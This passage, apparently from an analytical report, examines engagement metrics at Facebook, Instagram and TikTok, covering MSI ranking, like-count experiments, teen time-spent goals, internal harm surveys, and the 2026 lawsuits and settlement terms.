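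- a limit on posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares
- a demotion for posts at least two reshares from the original
- the removal of downstream MSI from every kind of content

Another 1% would serve as a control group. The authors preferred these changes because they altered how posts spread without anyone having to judge individual posts. They planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation, but also "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". The published pages don't include the results.

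In August 2021 Facebook announced wider tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of News Feed ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits. Facebook's researchers had been arguing something similar since 2019.

### Why demotions failed on the biggest posts

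Facebook's main alternative to changing the weights was demotion, which meant multiplying a suspect post's score by a fraction. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, reports cuts of 50% to 90%. Losing half its score was enough to push an ordinary post, which scored a few hundred, far down the feed.

In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached as much as a billion. A demotion that halved such a score left it at 500 million, and even a 90% cut left 100 million, still far above everything else in the feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working", one employee wrote. Demotions therefore had the least effect on the posts with the greatest reach, which did the most damage if they were harmful.

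Very high weights made such scores more likely. Facebook had let the multiplier for live video go as high as 600 to encourage the format, and staff found that this had contributed to "ultra-rapid virality" for several poor-quality videos. The company capped the multiplier at 60 after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

### The dispute over bonuses

When a senator asked why Zuckerberg would keep downstream MSI, Haugen said she didn't know for certain. She and Horwitz had puzzled over the records of the decision, and their best theory was that "people's bonuses are tied to MSI", so lowering the metric would cost employees money and some would leave. She stressed that this was "just our interpretation". Some reports dropped that qualification. The Nation Thailand's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen tells lawmakers that meaningful reform is necessary*, for example, presented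 the tie to bonuses as the company's reason.

After Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy, testified in April 2021, Senator Chris Coons asked the company in writing for a list of the metrics it used to judge and pay its product teams, particularly the News Feed team. The reply, signed by Meta as a company and dated 22 February 2023, contains no list (Meta, 2023). Meta wrote that managers' performance ratings drive pay, but that the process is "holistic and does not turn on any single goal or metric". Employees' goals include safety, security and engagement, and Meta said it would not consider a team successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content.

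The two accounts are compatible, since MSI could have been one factor among others in the ratings of people who worked on News Feed. Some link between MSI and pay is likely, because MSI was the team's goal and ratings affect pay. It is much less certain that bonuses explain Zuckerberg's decision, as Haugen also claims. Zuckerberg may have believed that MSI was good for users and for growth, although by then his ranking team had found that it no longer increased visits.

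Gizmodo notes that Zuckerberg has also denied to Congress that Facebook's goal was to increase the time people spend on it. Even if his denial is true, a team with no target for time spent can still have one for comments.

Meta's letter wrongly credits the 2018 ranking change with cutting time on Facebook by 50 million hours a day. That reduction came from changes Facebook had made before it launched MSI ranking.

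### Did the ranking polarize people?

Facebook answered the leaks mainly by denying that it had divided society. *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 memo to staff, argued that American polarization had been growing for decades before social media, and that it had fallen in several other countries where people use social media heavily. It added that polarizing posts also circulate on WhatsApp and iMessage, which don't rank anything. But the memo conceded that MSI made people more likely to come across posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. Zuckerberg also argued that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content.

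These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the chief cause of polarization. But Facebook's researchers had made a narrower claim, that MSI rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties were responding. Neither the history of American politics before 2004 nor the example of WhatsApp has any bearing on that claim. WhatsApp shows that divisive posts can spread without ranking, but ranking could still make them spread more.

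In MSI's first year, outside economists paid randomly chosen Americans to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the November 2018 elections (Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2020, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*). Compared with a control group, these people knew less about the news and had less polarized views on policy, but they did not dislike the other party significantly less. Some of the same researchers helped run a much larger version over six weeks in 2020, with almost 20,000 Facebook users, and found effects close to zero on both kinds of polarization. Neither result isolates the ranking system, because deactivation removes all of Facebook, including friends, groups and advertisements.

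Two experiments from the 2020 election come closer. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil content, but they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. In a companion study, the team removed all reshared posts from users' feeds, a far more drastic step than dropping downstream MSI. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events, but they became no less polarized.

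These results make it unlikely that Facebook's ranking was quickly making individual users more extreme. They also suggest that a chronological feed is not a simple cure, since it increased exposure to untrustworthy sources.

Critics have raised two main problems. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook introduced emergency ranking measures around the election, during the experiment. They estimated that the share of news from untrustworthy sources in users' feeds fell by about a quarter while the measures were in force. The ordinary feed in the comparison therefore contained a smaller share of such news than usual. In its 2021 memo, Facebook confirmed that it used such measures before and after Election Day, and called them "blunt instruments". The experiment also began around the time Facebook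 cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, months after it had removed downstream MSI from political posts. Because the experiment tested a feed that Facebook had already partly repaired, its results can't show that the 2018 ranking system was harmless.

The other problem is independence, because Meta's employees handled the raw data, although the academics controlled what they published. Michael Wagner, whom the project invited as an observer, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement with Meta "independence by permission."

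None of these experiments tests what the Polish and Spanish parties described. Like Facebook's own tests before the launch, they changed the feed for too few people to alter what parties posted, and any extra attacks the ranking encouraged could reach both groups. Measuring that effect would require applying different ranking rules to whole countries for long enough that politicians noticed. Facebook came close in 2018, when it reduced its reliance on MSI in 11 countries, but it did so to keep people using the app, and no published research compares what politicians posted there.

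### The feed in 2025 and 2026

After January 2021, Facebook reduced the role of politics more than it disclosed publicly. A Wall Street Journal report excerpted on Election Law Blog describes 18 months of changes to how the company promoted political and health posts, including a plan to end all recommendations of political content that it considered but did not carry out. Meta reversed course in January 2025, when policy chief Joel Kaplan announced in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Facebook would treat political posts from people and Pages a user follows more like any other content. It would rank them using explicit signals such as likes and implicit ones such as whether the user views them, and would recommend more political posts to people who seemed to want them.

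The feed has also moved away from posts by friends and family, which MSI was supposed to favor. In November 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at posts from friends. Much of the rest went to recommended videos from strangers. In October 2025 Zuckerberg presented it to investors as a success that better recommendations had increased time spent on Facebook by 5% in a single quarter. In 2018 he had presented a 5% fall as a sign that Facebook was putting people's well-being first.

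Parts of the 2018 design survive. Predicted comments and shares still count toward a post's score. Meta also estimates the further replies that those comments and shares will bring, a measure that resembles downstream MSI. Meta does not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much a predicted "worth your time" answer counts relative to a long comment.

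## Instagram: time-spent goals and hidden like counts

When Zuckerberg announced the switch to MSI in January 2018, he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. But in a December 2015 email, he had listed among the company's goals a 12% increase in time spent on its platforms over the next three years, and a 10% increase between 2016 and 2021 on Instagram, which Facebook had bought in 2012. Both figures come from the states' lawsuit against Meta, as reported in Maryland Matters' *Meta admits it does ‘very little’ to keep underage users off its*. Lawyers have since shown juries many more documents about Instagram's goals, mostly in 2026.

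### Minutes as a goal

The 2015 targets were modest, at less than 4% a year (12% over three years) and about 2% a year (10% over five years). YouTube's billion-hour goal had required growth of more than 60% a year, but much of that could come from new viewers. If Zuckerberg meant minutes per person, the usual meaning of "time spent", the company could reach his targets only by getting the average user to stay longer.

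By late 2016 the company's main concern was teenagers. That spring, an investment bank's survey of young people found Snapchat more popular than Instagram, and according to Tennessee's complaint against Meta, Zuckerberg told executives to get teenagers to spend more time on the company's apps. The NZ Herald reported that in November an employee wrote to executives that the "overall company goal is total teen time spent" and that participating teams should put at least 50% more people on projects for teenagers. The employee was describing a goal for the whole company, though The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* describes it as Instagram's. The court copy hides the employee's name, so outsiders can't tell whether the employee set the goal or was passing it on. But other staff noted that Zuckerberg had "decided our top priority for the company in 2017 is teens", according to California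 Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*, so the employee was probably reporting a real decision.

A company can raise the total time teenagers spend on its platform by attracting more of them or by keeping each one longer, and Facebook's staff studied both. An employee wrote in April 2017 that the company had been "researching time spent to find opportunities". Researchers had run long-running tests comparing people whose videos always played automatically with people whose videos never did. Auto-play increased total time for some users and only replaced other viewing for the rest.

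In a 2018 document, company staff wrote, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." An internal study titled "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones" looked at users aged roughly 10 to 12. A lawyer for the states summed up its finding as "the younger a kid is when they start using the app, the better." Instagram's minimum age is 13, but a 2015 internal estimate put the number of younger users at more than 4 million, or 30% of all American children aged 10 to 12.

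At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, the lawyer Mark Lanier showed Zuckerberg documents about increasing the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email more than ten years old. A team with a time-spent goal gets credit for underage users' minutes and loses that credit when the company removes their accounts, unless the company leaves those users out of its count.

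### Milestones and the word "goal"

Lanier's client in that trial was a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who said that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Lanier reminded Zuckerberg that he had told Congress he didn't give the Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time that people spend". *Zuckerberg Testifies in Youth Screen Addiction Trial* (2026), a Reuters report, dates that statement to 2024. Lanier then produced emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed for double-digit percentage increases in time spent.

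Zuckerberg answered that the company used to have such goals, but he had later decided against giving teams "specific goals around time". He said it had focused on "utility and value" since then. The early emails do not conflict with that answer or with his testimony to Congress, because he had testified in the present tense and the emails were already years old. Most of the exhibits about time spent date from 2018 or earlier, which fits his account.

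The exhibits from 2022 are harder to reconcile with what Zuckerberg told Congress. In one document, staff set out "milestones" for Instagram, with average use rising from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 in 2026. The document predates the period it covers, so these figures were either forecasts or targets. According to *Takeaways*, CNN's report on the hearing by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, Zuckerberg denied that milestones are goals and said, "If we do good work, this is something we expect to see." The milestones amount to a 15% increase in three years. In 2015, when Zuckerberg agrees that the company did have goals for time, the goal for Instagram was a 10% increase over about five years.

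A number is a goal rather than a forecast if people face consequences for missing it, and the published testimony doesn't settle whether anyone at Instagram would have faced any for ending 2026 at 43 minutes. But in a 2022 performance review, Mosseri, who had moved from News Feed to run Instagram in 2018, described his main goal as keeping the app culturally relevant "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens". In another document, he credited Reels, Instagram's short videos, with record time spent, and said his own "stretch goal" was to be on course to overtake TikTok on that measure. If the head of Instagram described his own success in terms of time spent, his staff had good reason to care about it too, whether or not they had a formal target.

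Zuckerberg told the jury that time was a "proxy" for whether people find Instagram valuable, and a way to compare it with competitors. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) quotes him as saying that "if something is valuable, then people will do it more". He distinguished using time as a measure from asking a team to get people to spend some amount of time. But telling a team to increase value and then judging its success by time spent is not very different from giving it a time goal.

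Zuckerberg's premise that more value leads to more use also doesn't justify treating time spent as a proxy for value. That requires the converse, that more use means more value. Lanier asked whether people might also use something more because it is addictive. Zuckerberg conceded that this can happen, but said, "I don't think that applies here." But in an internal "youth empathy" document that Lanier showed the jury, some of his staff had referred to "known negative effects" of more screen time, including disrupted sleep.

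Zuckerberg said it was a mischaracterization that Meta makes more money by maximizing the time people spend. He said teenagers account for less than 1% of its revenue because most of them have little money and so don't interest advertisers. This is a fair reply to the claim that Meta wanted teenagers for immediate advertising revenue, but a weak one to the retention study, which described young users as valuable because they would stay.

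Outsiders don't know whether Instagram reached its milestones, and even the historical figures are in dispute. Eslinger (2026), in *Meta Must Redo User Engagement Data In Mental Health MDL*, reported that a federal judge ordered Meta to supply new data on time spent after state lawyers argued that its first set skewed the times downward.

### Testing Instagram without like counts

Such measures affected how Instagram handled like counts. Every post displayed the number of likes it had received, and company researchers had found that this made some teenagers anxious. Under Project Daisy, which the company announced in November 2019, users could see like counts on their own posts but not on anyone else's. The company hoped to make sharing less stressful and reduce unfavorable comparisons with other people. It also hoped to show that it "cares about wellbeing" and to improve its reputation.

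*Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a draft discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reconstructs the project from the documents Haugen copied. Instagram compared users for whom it hid like counts with users for whom it did not. The table gives the effect of hiding the counts, with its margin of error.

| Instagram measure | All users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% ± 0.9 | |
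| Clicks on ads | −0.92% ± 0.30 | |
| Ads shown in the feed | −0.06% ± 0.19 | |
| Daily users | −0.09% ± 0.07 | +0.02% ± 0.16 |
| Visits | −0.28% ± 0.21 | −0.34% ± 0.40 |
| Time spent | −0.29% ± 0.24 | −0.19% ± 0.49 |
| Likes | −1.16% ± 0.32 | −1.04% ± 0.40 |
| Comments | −2.13% ± 0.70 | −2.67% ± 1.03 |

The plausible loss of revenue ranged from 0.1% to nearly 2%. People saw about as many ads as before but clicked on fewer of them. Teenagers gave fewer likes and comments, but any change in how often they visited or how long they stayed was too small for the test to detect. The Harvard paper's statement that engagement fell significantly among teenagers is therefore true of their likes and comments, but not of the time they spent on the app.

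Instagram also surveyed around 2,700 younger users in each group after three weeks and again after seven. These are their average answers at seven weeks, apparently on a five-point scale:

| Question to younger users | Counts visible | Counts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| How often did you compare your likes with other people's? | 2.64 | 2.44 |
| How much did you care about the number of likes you got? | 2.92 | 2.80 |
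| How easy was it to see which posts were popular? | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Would hiding counts make Instagram better for you? | 3.12 | 3.30 |
| How meaningful was the time you spent? | 3.21 | 3.16 |
| How good did you feel when looking at your feed? | 3.52 | 3.51 |

With the counts hidden, young people compared likes less often and cared about them less, which was what the designers had most directly intended. They also liked the idea more once they had tried it. One told researchers that a post that flopped would no longer be embarrassing, because nobody else would know. But these effects were small. The largest that the paper lists for younger users is a correlation of 0.07, so having the counts hidden explained about 0.5% of the variation in their answers.

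The test did not show that young people felt any better. Their answers to the question about feeling good were almost identical in the two groups, and with samples this large, even a rise of a tenth of a point would probably have been visible. Older users with hidden counts felt slightly worse after three weeks, but the difference had mostly gone by the seventh. According to the Harvard paper's summary, Daisy had "positive effects" on teenagers' well-being, but this claim seems to rest on the teenagers' opinion that hidden counts made Instagram better. That opinion deserves some weight, but it is not the same as an improvement in mood. The average could hide a benefit to a minority of anxious teenagers, and seven weeks may be too short to change how someone feels about being judged.

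Facebook ran its own test, only in Australia. The revenue estimate, −0.23% ± 2.29, was too imprecise to be of much use, but hiding the counts clearly reduced MSI, by 1.65% for reactions and 0.79% for comments. The paper's survey figures for this test are unreliable because its text and table conflict. According to the text, younger users worried less about being judged and thought the change was good for them, but the table shows these differences reversed. The table also shows people finding popular posts more easily without the counts, which is unlikely, so its two columns have probably been swapped.

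### From "a judgment call" to an optional setting

The researchers tentatively recommended hiding like counts on Instagram. They admitted that their findings didn't strongly support doing so, so launching was "a judgment call". They were swayed by "overwhelmingly positive responses from policy makers, press, and academics" and by a belief that the change could help define Instagram's values. They advised against hiding the counts on Facebook, because like counts were "not a top concern for people" there and Daisy had done little to reduce the concern. The plan was to launch on Instagram on 3 March 2020 and to "ensure credit ladders up to the Facebook company".

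The launch didn't happen. In a later document, staff weighed whether to go ahead after more research and some adjustments, or to block the launch because Daisy had failed to meet commercial requirements, including revenue targets. Instagram released the feature in May 2021, 14 months late, as a setting that was off by default. The company said that not seeing like counts "was beneficial for some, and annoying to others", because people use the counts to find out what is popular.

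After Zuckerberg testified, Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told the Associated Press that Zuckerberg and other executives had prevented Instagram from getting rid of visible like counts (*Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial*, 2026). The documents support part of this. Revenue was formally a reason for blocking the launch, and a former Facebook analyst told the Harvard researchers that nothing with such implications for advertising would pass without approval from senior managers, "namely Mark". But that analyst left in 2019, before the decision, and no published document records who made it. The company's own researchers also didn't think they had strong evidence of a benefit from hiding the counts, so executives weren't overruling such evidence.

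Making the setting optional was a reasonable response to mixed feedback from adults, but it is harder to defend for teenagers. The benefits were greater among younger users, and a setting that people have to find and turn on will miss many of those it might help. Hiding the counts only for teenagers would also have been cheap. If teenagers brought in less than 1% of Meta's revenue, as Zuckerberg testified in 2026, losing 1% of that would have cost the company less than 0.01% of its revenue. The main obstacle may have been that the company judged Daisy by its effect on all users, so a change for a small group looked like a 1% loss across all of Instagram.

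### Two ways of counting harm

Arturo Béjar was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram. He was the states' first witness when their case against Meta went to trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026. His main complaint was that the company measured harm in a way that made it look rare.

Meta's public measure is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that are views of material breaking a particular rule. The alternative is to ask people what has happened to them. In an internal survey from 2021, Instagram asked users aged 13 to 15 about a single week:

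| Experience in the past week | Share of users aged 13–15 |
|---|---|
| Witnessed bullying | 27% |
| Compared themselves unfavorably with others | 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Saw violent content | 12.8% |
| Saw content about self-harm | 8.4% |

Béjar described the gap between the two kinds of measure in an email to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. He wrote that young people "were experiencing harm at extraordinarily high rates", and testified that a parent "would have wanted to have known".

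Both measures can be accurate at once. Suppose that every teenager sees 2,000 posts a week and that posts about self-harm turn up at random. If about 44 in every million views are of such posts, Meta could truthfully report a prevalence of 0.0044%, while 8.4% of teenagers, or about one in twelve, would see at least one in a given week. Prevalence is useful to an engineer who wants to know how well a filter works, but a parent would want to know the share of teenagers who see the material.

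Prevalence also covers only what Meta's rules forbid, so it misses cruel remarks that break no rule. It probably misses most unwanted advances too, since they are likely to come in private messages instead of posts. In surveys, teenagers may misremember which week something happened, they disagree about what counts as bullying, and those who have had bad experiences may be more willing to answer. Still, these survey errors would have to be very large for the 13% figure to reflect a rare event.

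Béjar told the court, "This is a company that is incredible at taking a metric and reducing it." He argued that Meta could reduce the amount of harm users reported if it made that number a goal. The prediction is plausible, but Goodhart's law applies to surveys too, so a team under pressure to lower the figure might reword the question or make the survey easier to skip.

Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, said there was "no dispute" that some users struggle, but argued that research shows no clear link between teenagers' use of the apps and lower well-being. He pointed to the time-management tools Meta introduced in 2018 and the special accounts for teenagers it introduced in 2024. Both sides quoted the same survey of how people felt after using the apps. The states emphasized the one teenager in five who felt worse, while Meta emphasized the 41% who felt positive. Neither figure shows what the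 apps caused, since the survey had no comparison group of teenagers who didn't use them. Schmidt's point about research is a serious answer to the claim that Instagram damages mental health in general, but not to Béjar's claim, because an unwanted sexual advance is a harm whether or not it changes a teenager's average mood.

### Verdicts and a settlement

In March 2026, the jury in Kaley's Los Angeles trial found Meta and YouTube liable, and she received a total of $6 million (Fortune, 2026). YouTube said it would appeal, so the verdict may not be final. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. In New Mexico's separate case over harm to young people, The Next Web puts the total against Meta at $942 million, which appears to include a $567 million fund that a court ordered in August. The Los Angeles verdict concerned one young woman's injuries, so it did not decide whether milestones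 are goals or whether Zuckerberg had misled Congress.

The Oakland trial might have come closer. About six weeks before it opened, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Meta had failed to meet the notice and parental consent requirements of a federal children's privacy law. According to The Next Web's *Judge clears states to try claim that Meta hooked children*, she left for trial whether Meta's apps are addictive and whether the company had falsely denied designing them that way. Four states (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) went first, on behalf of a group of 29. The eight jurors could only advise the judge, who would have decided the case herself, but Meta settled on 26 August, eight days after the trial began.

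*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts Meta's maximum payment at $17.1 billion, although headlines from Insurance Journal and EPIC gave $18 billion. About $12 billion of that is guaranteed. Most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments. The agreement covers 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The first payment was due by 26 September, according to PPC Land.

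These are the main terms for users under 18, as set out in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026):

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift and which falls to one hour if rival platforms accept similar terms
- a block on use from midnight to 6 a.m., which would widen to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. on the same condition
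- no notifications at night or during school hours, unless someone changes the default
- the option of a feed that isn't personalized
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- no display of like or reaction counts

Project Daisy has thus returned as a legal requirement, at least for teenagers. The Attorney General calls the last item a ban, while Bansal and Hendrix describe it as hiding the counts "by default", which might allow users to turn them back on. Meta's experiment suggests that teenagers will compare likes somewhat less but that their mood won't noticeably improve. The change has so little downside that even a small benefit justifies it.

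### Limits on features, and what the auditor can see

The restrictions described in the published summaries don't forbid Meta from setting a goal for time spent, judging an executive by how many minutes people spend on the app, or rejecting a safety change because it lowers engagement. The summaries also don't mention the weights in Instagram's ranking score. The restrictions apply mostly to the product, where regulators and parents can check them. A company can comply with all of them and still ask its teams to maximize time spent within those limits.

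The 2022 milestones had the average user at 46 minutes a day by 2026. If teenagers are near that average, Instagram could more than double their use before the typical teenager reached the two-hour limit. The limit will matter most to the heaviest users. Kaley's lawyer said that her highest recorded use was 16 hours in one day. A limit that only a parent can lift would have cut that to two hours, provided Meta knew her age. She had started using Instagram at 9, so the system for detecting children's ages matters at least as much as the limit.

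The unpersonalized feed has a similar weakness, because users have to choose it in the settings. When researchers gave Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020, those users spent much less time on the app, but they didn't have to turn the feed on themselves. Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement also leaves in place infinite scroll, the design in which a feed never ends.

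One term, which requires Meta to respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours, does work like an internal goal. Someone at the company will have to be responsible for meeting that target, and Béjar's remark about Meta's skill with metrics suggests Meta will meet it. But the target measures only speed, so a quick reply that a post breaks no rules counts the same as a quick response that removes a blackmailer.

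An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general must both approve, will check that Meta complies. The auditor can question staff and examine systems, raw data, and internal documents and communications as far as necessary to evaluate how Meta carries out the terms. That could include goals and launch decisions related to a required feature, such as a target that rewarded a team for letting teenagers get around the night block. It doesn't clearly include a general review of how Instagram chooses its metrics. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

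The states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, according to Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety. Parents are therefore unlikely to see the data and judge the risks for themselves. Béjar told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement needed "effectiveness obligations" requiring Meta to show that teenagers were coming to less harm. He wanted someone other than Meta to measure that harm by recording what young people experience.

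## TikTok: return visits and time spent

One of TikTok's targets was also time spent, the measure on which Adam Mosseri hoped Instagram would overtake it. ByteDance, a Chinese company, launched the app outside China in 2017. TikTok opens on the For You feed, an endless series of short videos that play automatically. In December 2021 the New York Times described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing wrote to explain the feed to nontechnical colleagues. According to *What makes TikTok tick*, the Times got it from an employee who was disturbed that TikTok was distributing videos that could encourage self-harm. The Times did not publish the document, but Gizmodo reported that a TikTok spokesperson confirmed it was authentic.

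### The goals and the formula

Smith's *How TikTok reads your mind* lists the algorithm's four main goals as "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". These could justify almost any decision, but the working targets were narrower. Inverse's *TikTok internal docs reveal just how simple it is* quotes the Times as saying that the company's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users. To do this, it chose to optimize for retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent.

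Kentucky's 2024 complaint against TikTok reproduces the document's simplified formula for scoring a video:

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

This is the same kind of weighted sum that Facebook and Instagram use. P is a predicted probability, E(playtime) is how long the user is expected to watch, and each V, or value, is the weight TikTok gives to an action or a unit of viewing time. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) reports that he attributed TikTok's advantage to its enormous volumes of data and highly engaged users.

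TikTok's actual values are not public. The example below uses invented values and predictions. A like is worth 10 points, a comment 20, each second of viewing 0.2 and a play 1.

| Video | Like | Comment | Playtime | Play | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-second dance | 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | 11 × 0.2 = 2.2 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 4.3 |
| 45-second talk about loneliness | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 | 28 × 0.2 = 5.6 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 6.8 |

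The user is five times as likely to like the dance, but the talk ranks first because the user will probably watch more of it. TikTok would have to cut the value of a second from 0.2 to about 0.05 for the dance to rank first. Unlike liking a video, continuing to watch it doesn't require a decision. Because TikTok's videos are short and start automatically, the company measures how long a user watches dozens of them in a single sitting.

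### Why TikTok limited repetition

The formula scores each video separately, so if a user lingers on one video about loneliness, many more like it may get high predicted scores. TikTok prepares videos in groups of eight, which staff call "loads". According to an internal presentation quoted in the complaint, a new user's first load comes from a small pool of very popular videos that have passed moderation. As the software detects an interest, it recommends more and more similar videos, until the feed has "converged".

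The engineers saw a problem with this. *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021) quotes the document's warning that a user who keeps getting the same kind of video "would quickly get bored and close the app". TikTok's remedy was an occasional "forced recommendation" of something new.

The stated reason for this variety was to keep people from leaving, though it may well make the app more enjoyable too. It seems to have kept them on the app. When TikTok surveyed users about why they struggled to manage their time there, one of the main reasons was "not knowing what the next video will be". A limit designed to prevent boredom also does little for a user who doesn't get bored with sad videos.

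### 260 videos in a week

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued TikTok on 8 October 2024, the same day as more than a dozen other attorneys general. The state had blacked out the passages that drew on TikTok's confidential documents, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio exposed about 30 pages by copying the hidden text and pasting it elsewhere. A judge then sealed the whole complaint at the state's request, NPR reported (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*).

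The most widely repeated claim from those pages is that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes. The state calculated that time itself in the complaint, by multiplying 260 videos, a figure from an internal TikTok presentation, by eight seconds, the length of a very short video.

The presentation, which was about retention, described three "moments" for new users. The first was watching a video at all. The second came after 20 videos on the first day, when the user begins to notice that the feed is personal. The third came after 260 videos in the first week, when new users "start to form a habit of coming to TikTok regularly". That is about 37 videos a day, or about 19 minutes of daily viewing if the average video ran for 30 seconds. As the researcher Linda Charmaraman cautioned in an interview with NPR Illinois (2024), the reports did not make clear whether people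 had to watch the 260 videos in a row.

Like Facebook's target of ten friends in 14 days, the figure doesn't show cause and effect, since people who enjoy TikTok will both watch more in the first week and return in the second. A habit also isn't necessarily an addiction. The complaint applies the figure to minors, although the presentation's chart refers to new users in general.

Kentucky had better evidence of compulsive use in an internal TikTok study, the "TikTank Report". The report concluded that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that users needed better tools to manage it. It also found that the biggest deterrent to using TikTok was users' belief that it was addictive. TikTok therefore had a commercial reason to make people feel more in control, whether or not they spent less time on the app.

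### The screen-time prompt

By spring 2020, TikTok could not recruit many more American teenagers. It estimated that at least 95% of those with smartphones used the app every month, and concluded in a presentation that it had "hit a ceiling among young users". It could still get them to visit more often or stay longer. Daily users under 18 already averaged 106 minutes a day, 25% more than adults.

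TikTok then introduced a tool that it publicly calls a limit, which by default showed a prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day. In an experiment, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, which was still about 47 minutes over the limit.

According to the passage quoted in Louisville Public Media's *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024), TikTok judged the tool by three "success metrics", and the first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". The state says none of the three measured whether teenagers spent less time on the app.

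Managers set limits on how far screen time could fall. Zhu Wenjia, TikTok's global head of research and development, would accept a 5% drop in "stay time" from screen-time features for "special user groups like minors and excessive users", provided that retention did not suffer. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the lawsuit also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" of the time limit if it reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. The table applies each standard to the experiment.

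| Standard | Result for a fall from 108.5 to 107 minutes |
|---|---|
| Teenagers spend substantially less time on TikTok (not one of TikTok's metrics) | Fails |
| Stay time falls by no more than 5%, or 5.4 minutes | Passes |
| Staff reconsider the design if use falls by more than 10%, or 10.9 minutes | No action needed |
| Media coverage improves public trust | Does not depend on minutes |

Under these rules, the prompt could fail by reducing screen time too much but not by reducing it too little. Bringing the average teenager down to 60 minutes would have cut use by 45%, more than four times the drop that would have made TikTok reconsider the design. The state says TikTok did not try to make the prompt more effective after seeing the result.

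A guardrail on time spent is normal for an ordinary change, such as a new button. It makes much less sense for a tool meant to help people who spend too long on the app, because it limits how much the tool can help them. Instagram's test of hidden like counts was better designed in this respect, because its researchers also measured the benefit they hoped for.

TikTok's staff expected the feature to have little effect on stay time because it was "only improving awareness and is not an intervention". One employee wrote in a chat that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent, but should improve user experience and satisfaction", and so "finally contribute to DAU and retention". Letting people know how long they have been scrolling and leaving the decision to them is a reasonable aim. But TikTok could have tested for that by asking teenagers to estimate their daily minutes or say whether they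 felt more in control, neither of which press coverage measures.

### TikTok's objections

TikTok spokesman Alex Haurek told NPR that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also called it "highly irresponsible" of NPR to publish material under a court seal.

The complaint about selective quotation has some merit. The 35-minute claim presents a week's viewing as a single sitting. Allyn and colleagues also quote the employee's words about not reducing time spent and about daily users, but leave out "user experience and satisfaction". They attribute the words they do quote to two different people.

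The objection that the documents are outdated is weaker for the screen-time experiment. In the same statement, Haurek listed "default screentime limits" among TikTok's "robust safeguards", so the company was still relying on the tool in 2024. If it had since redesigned the prompt or got a better result, it could have given the new figure.

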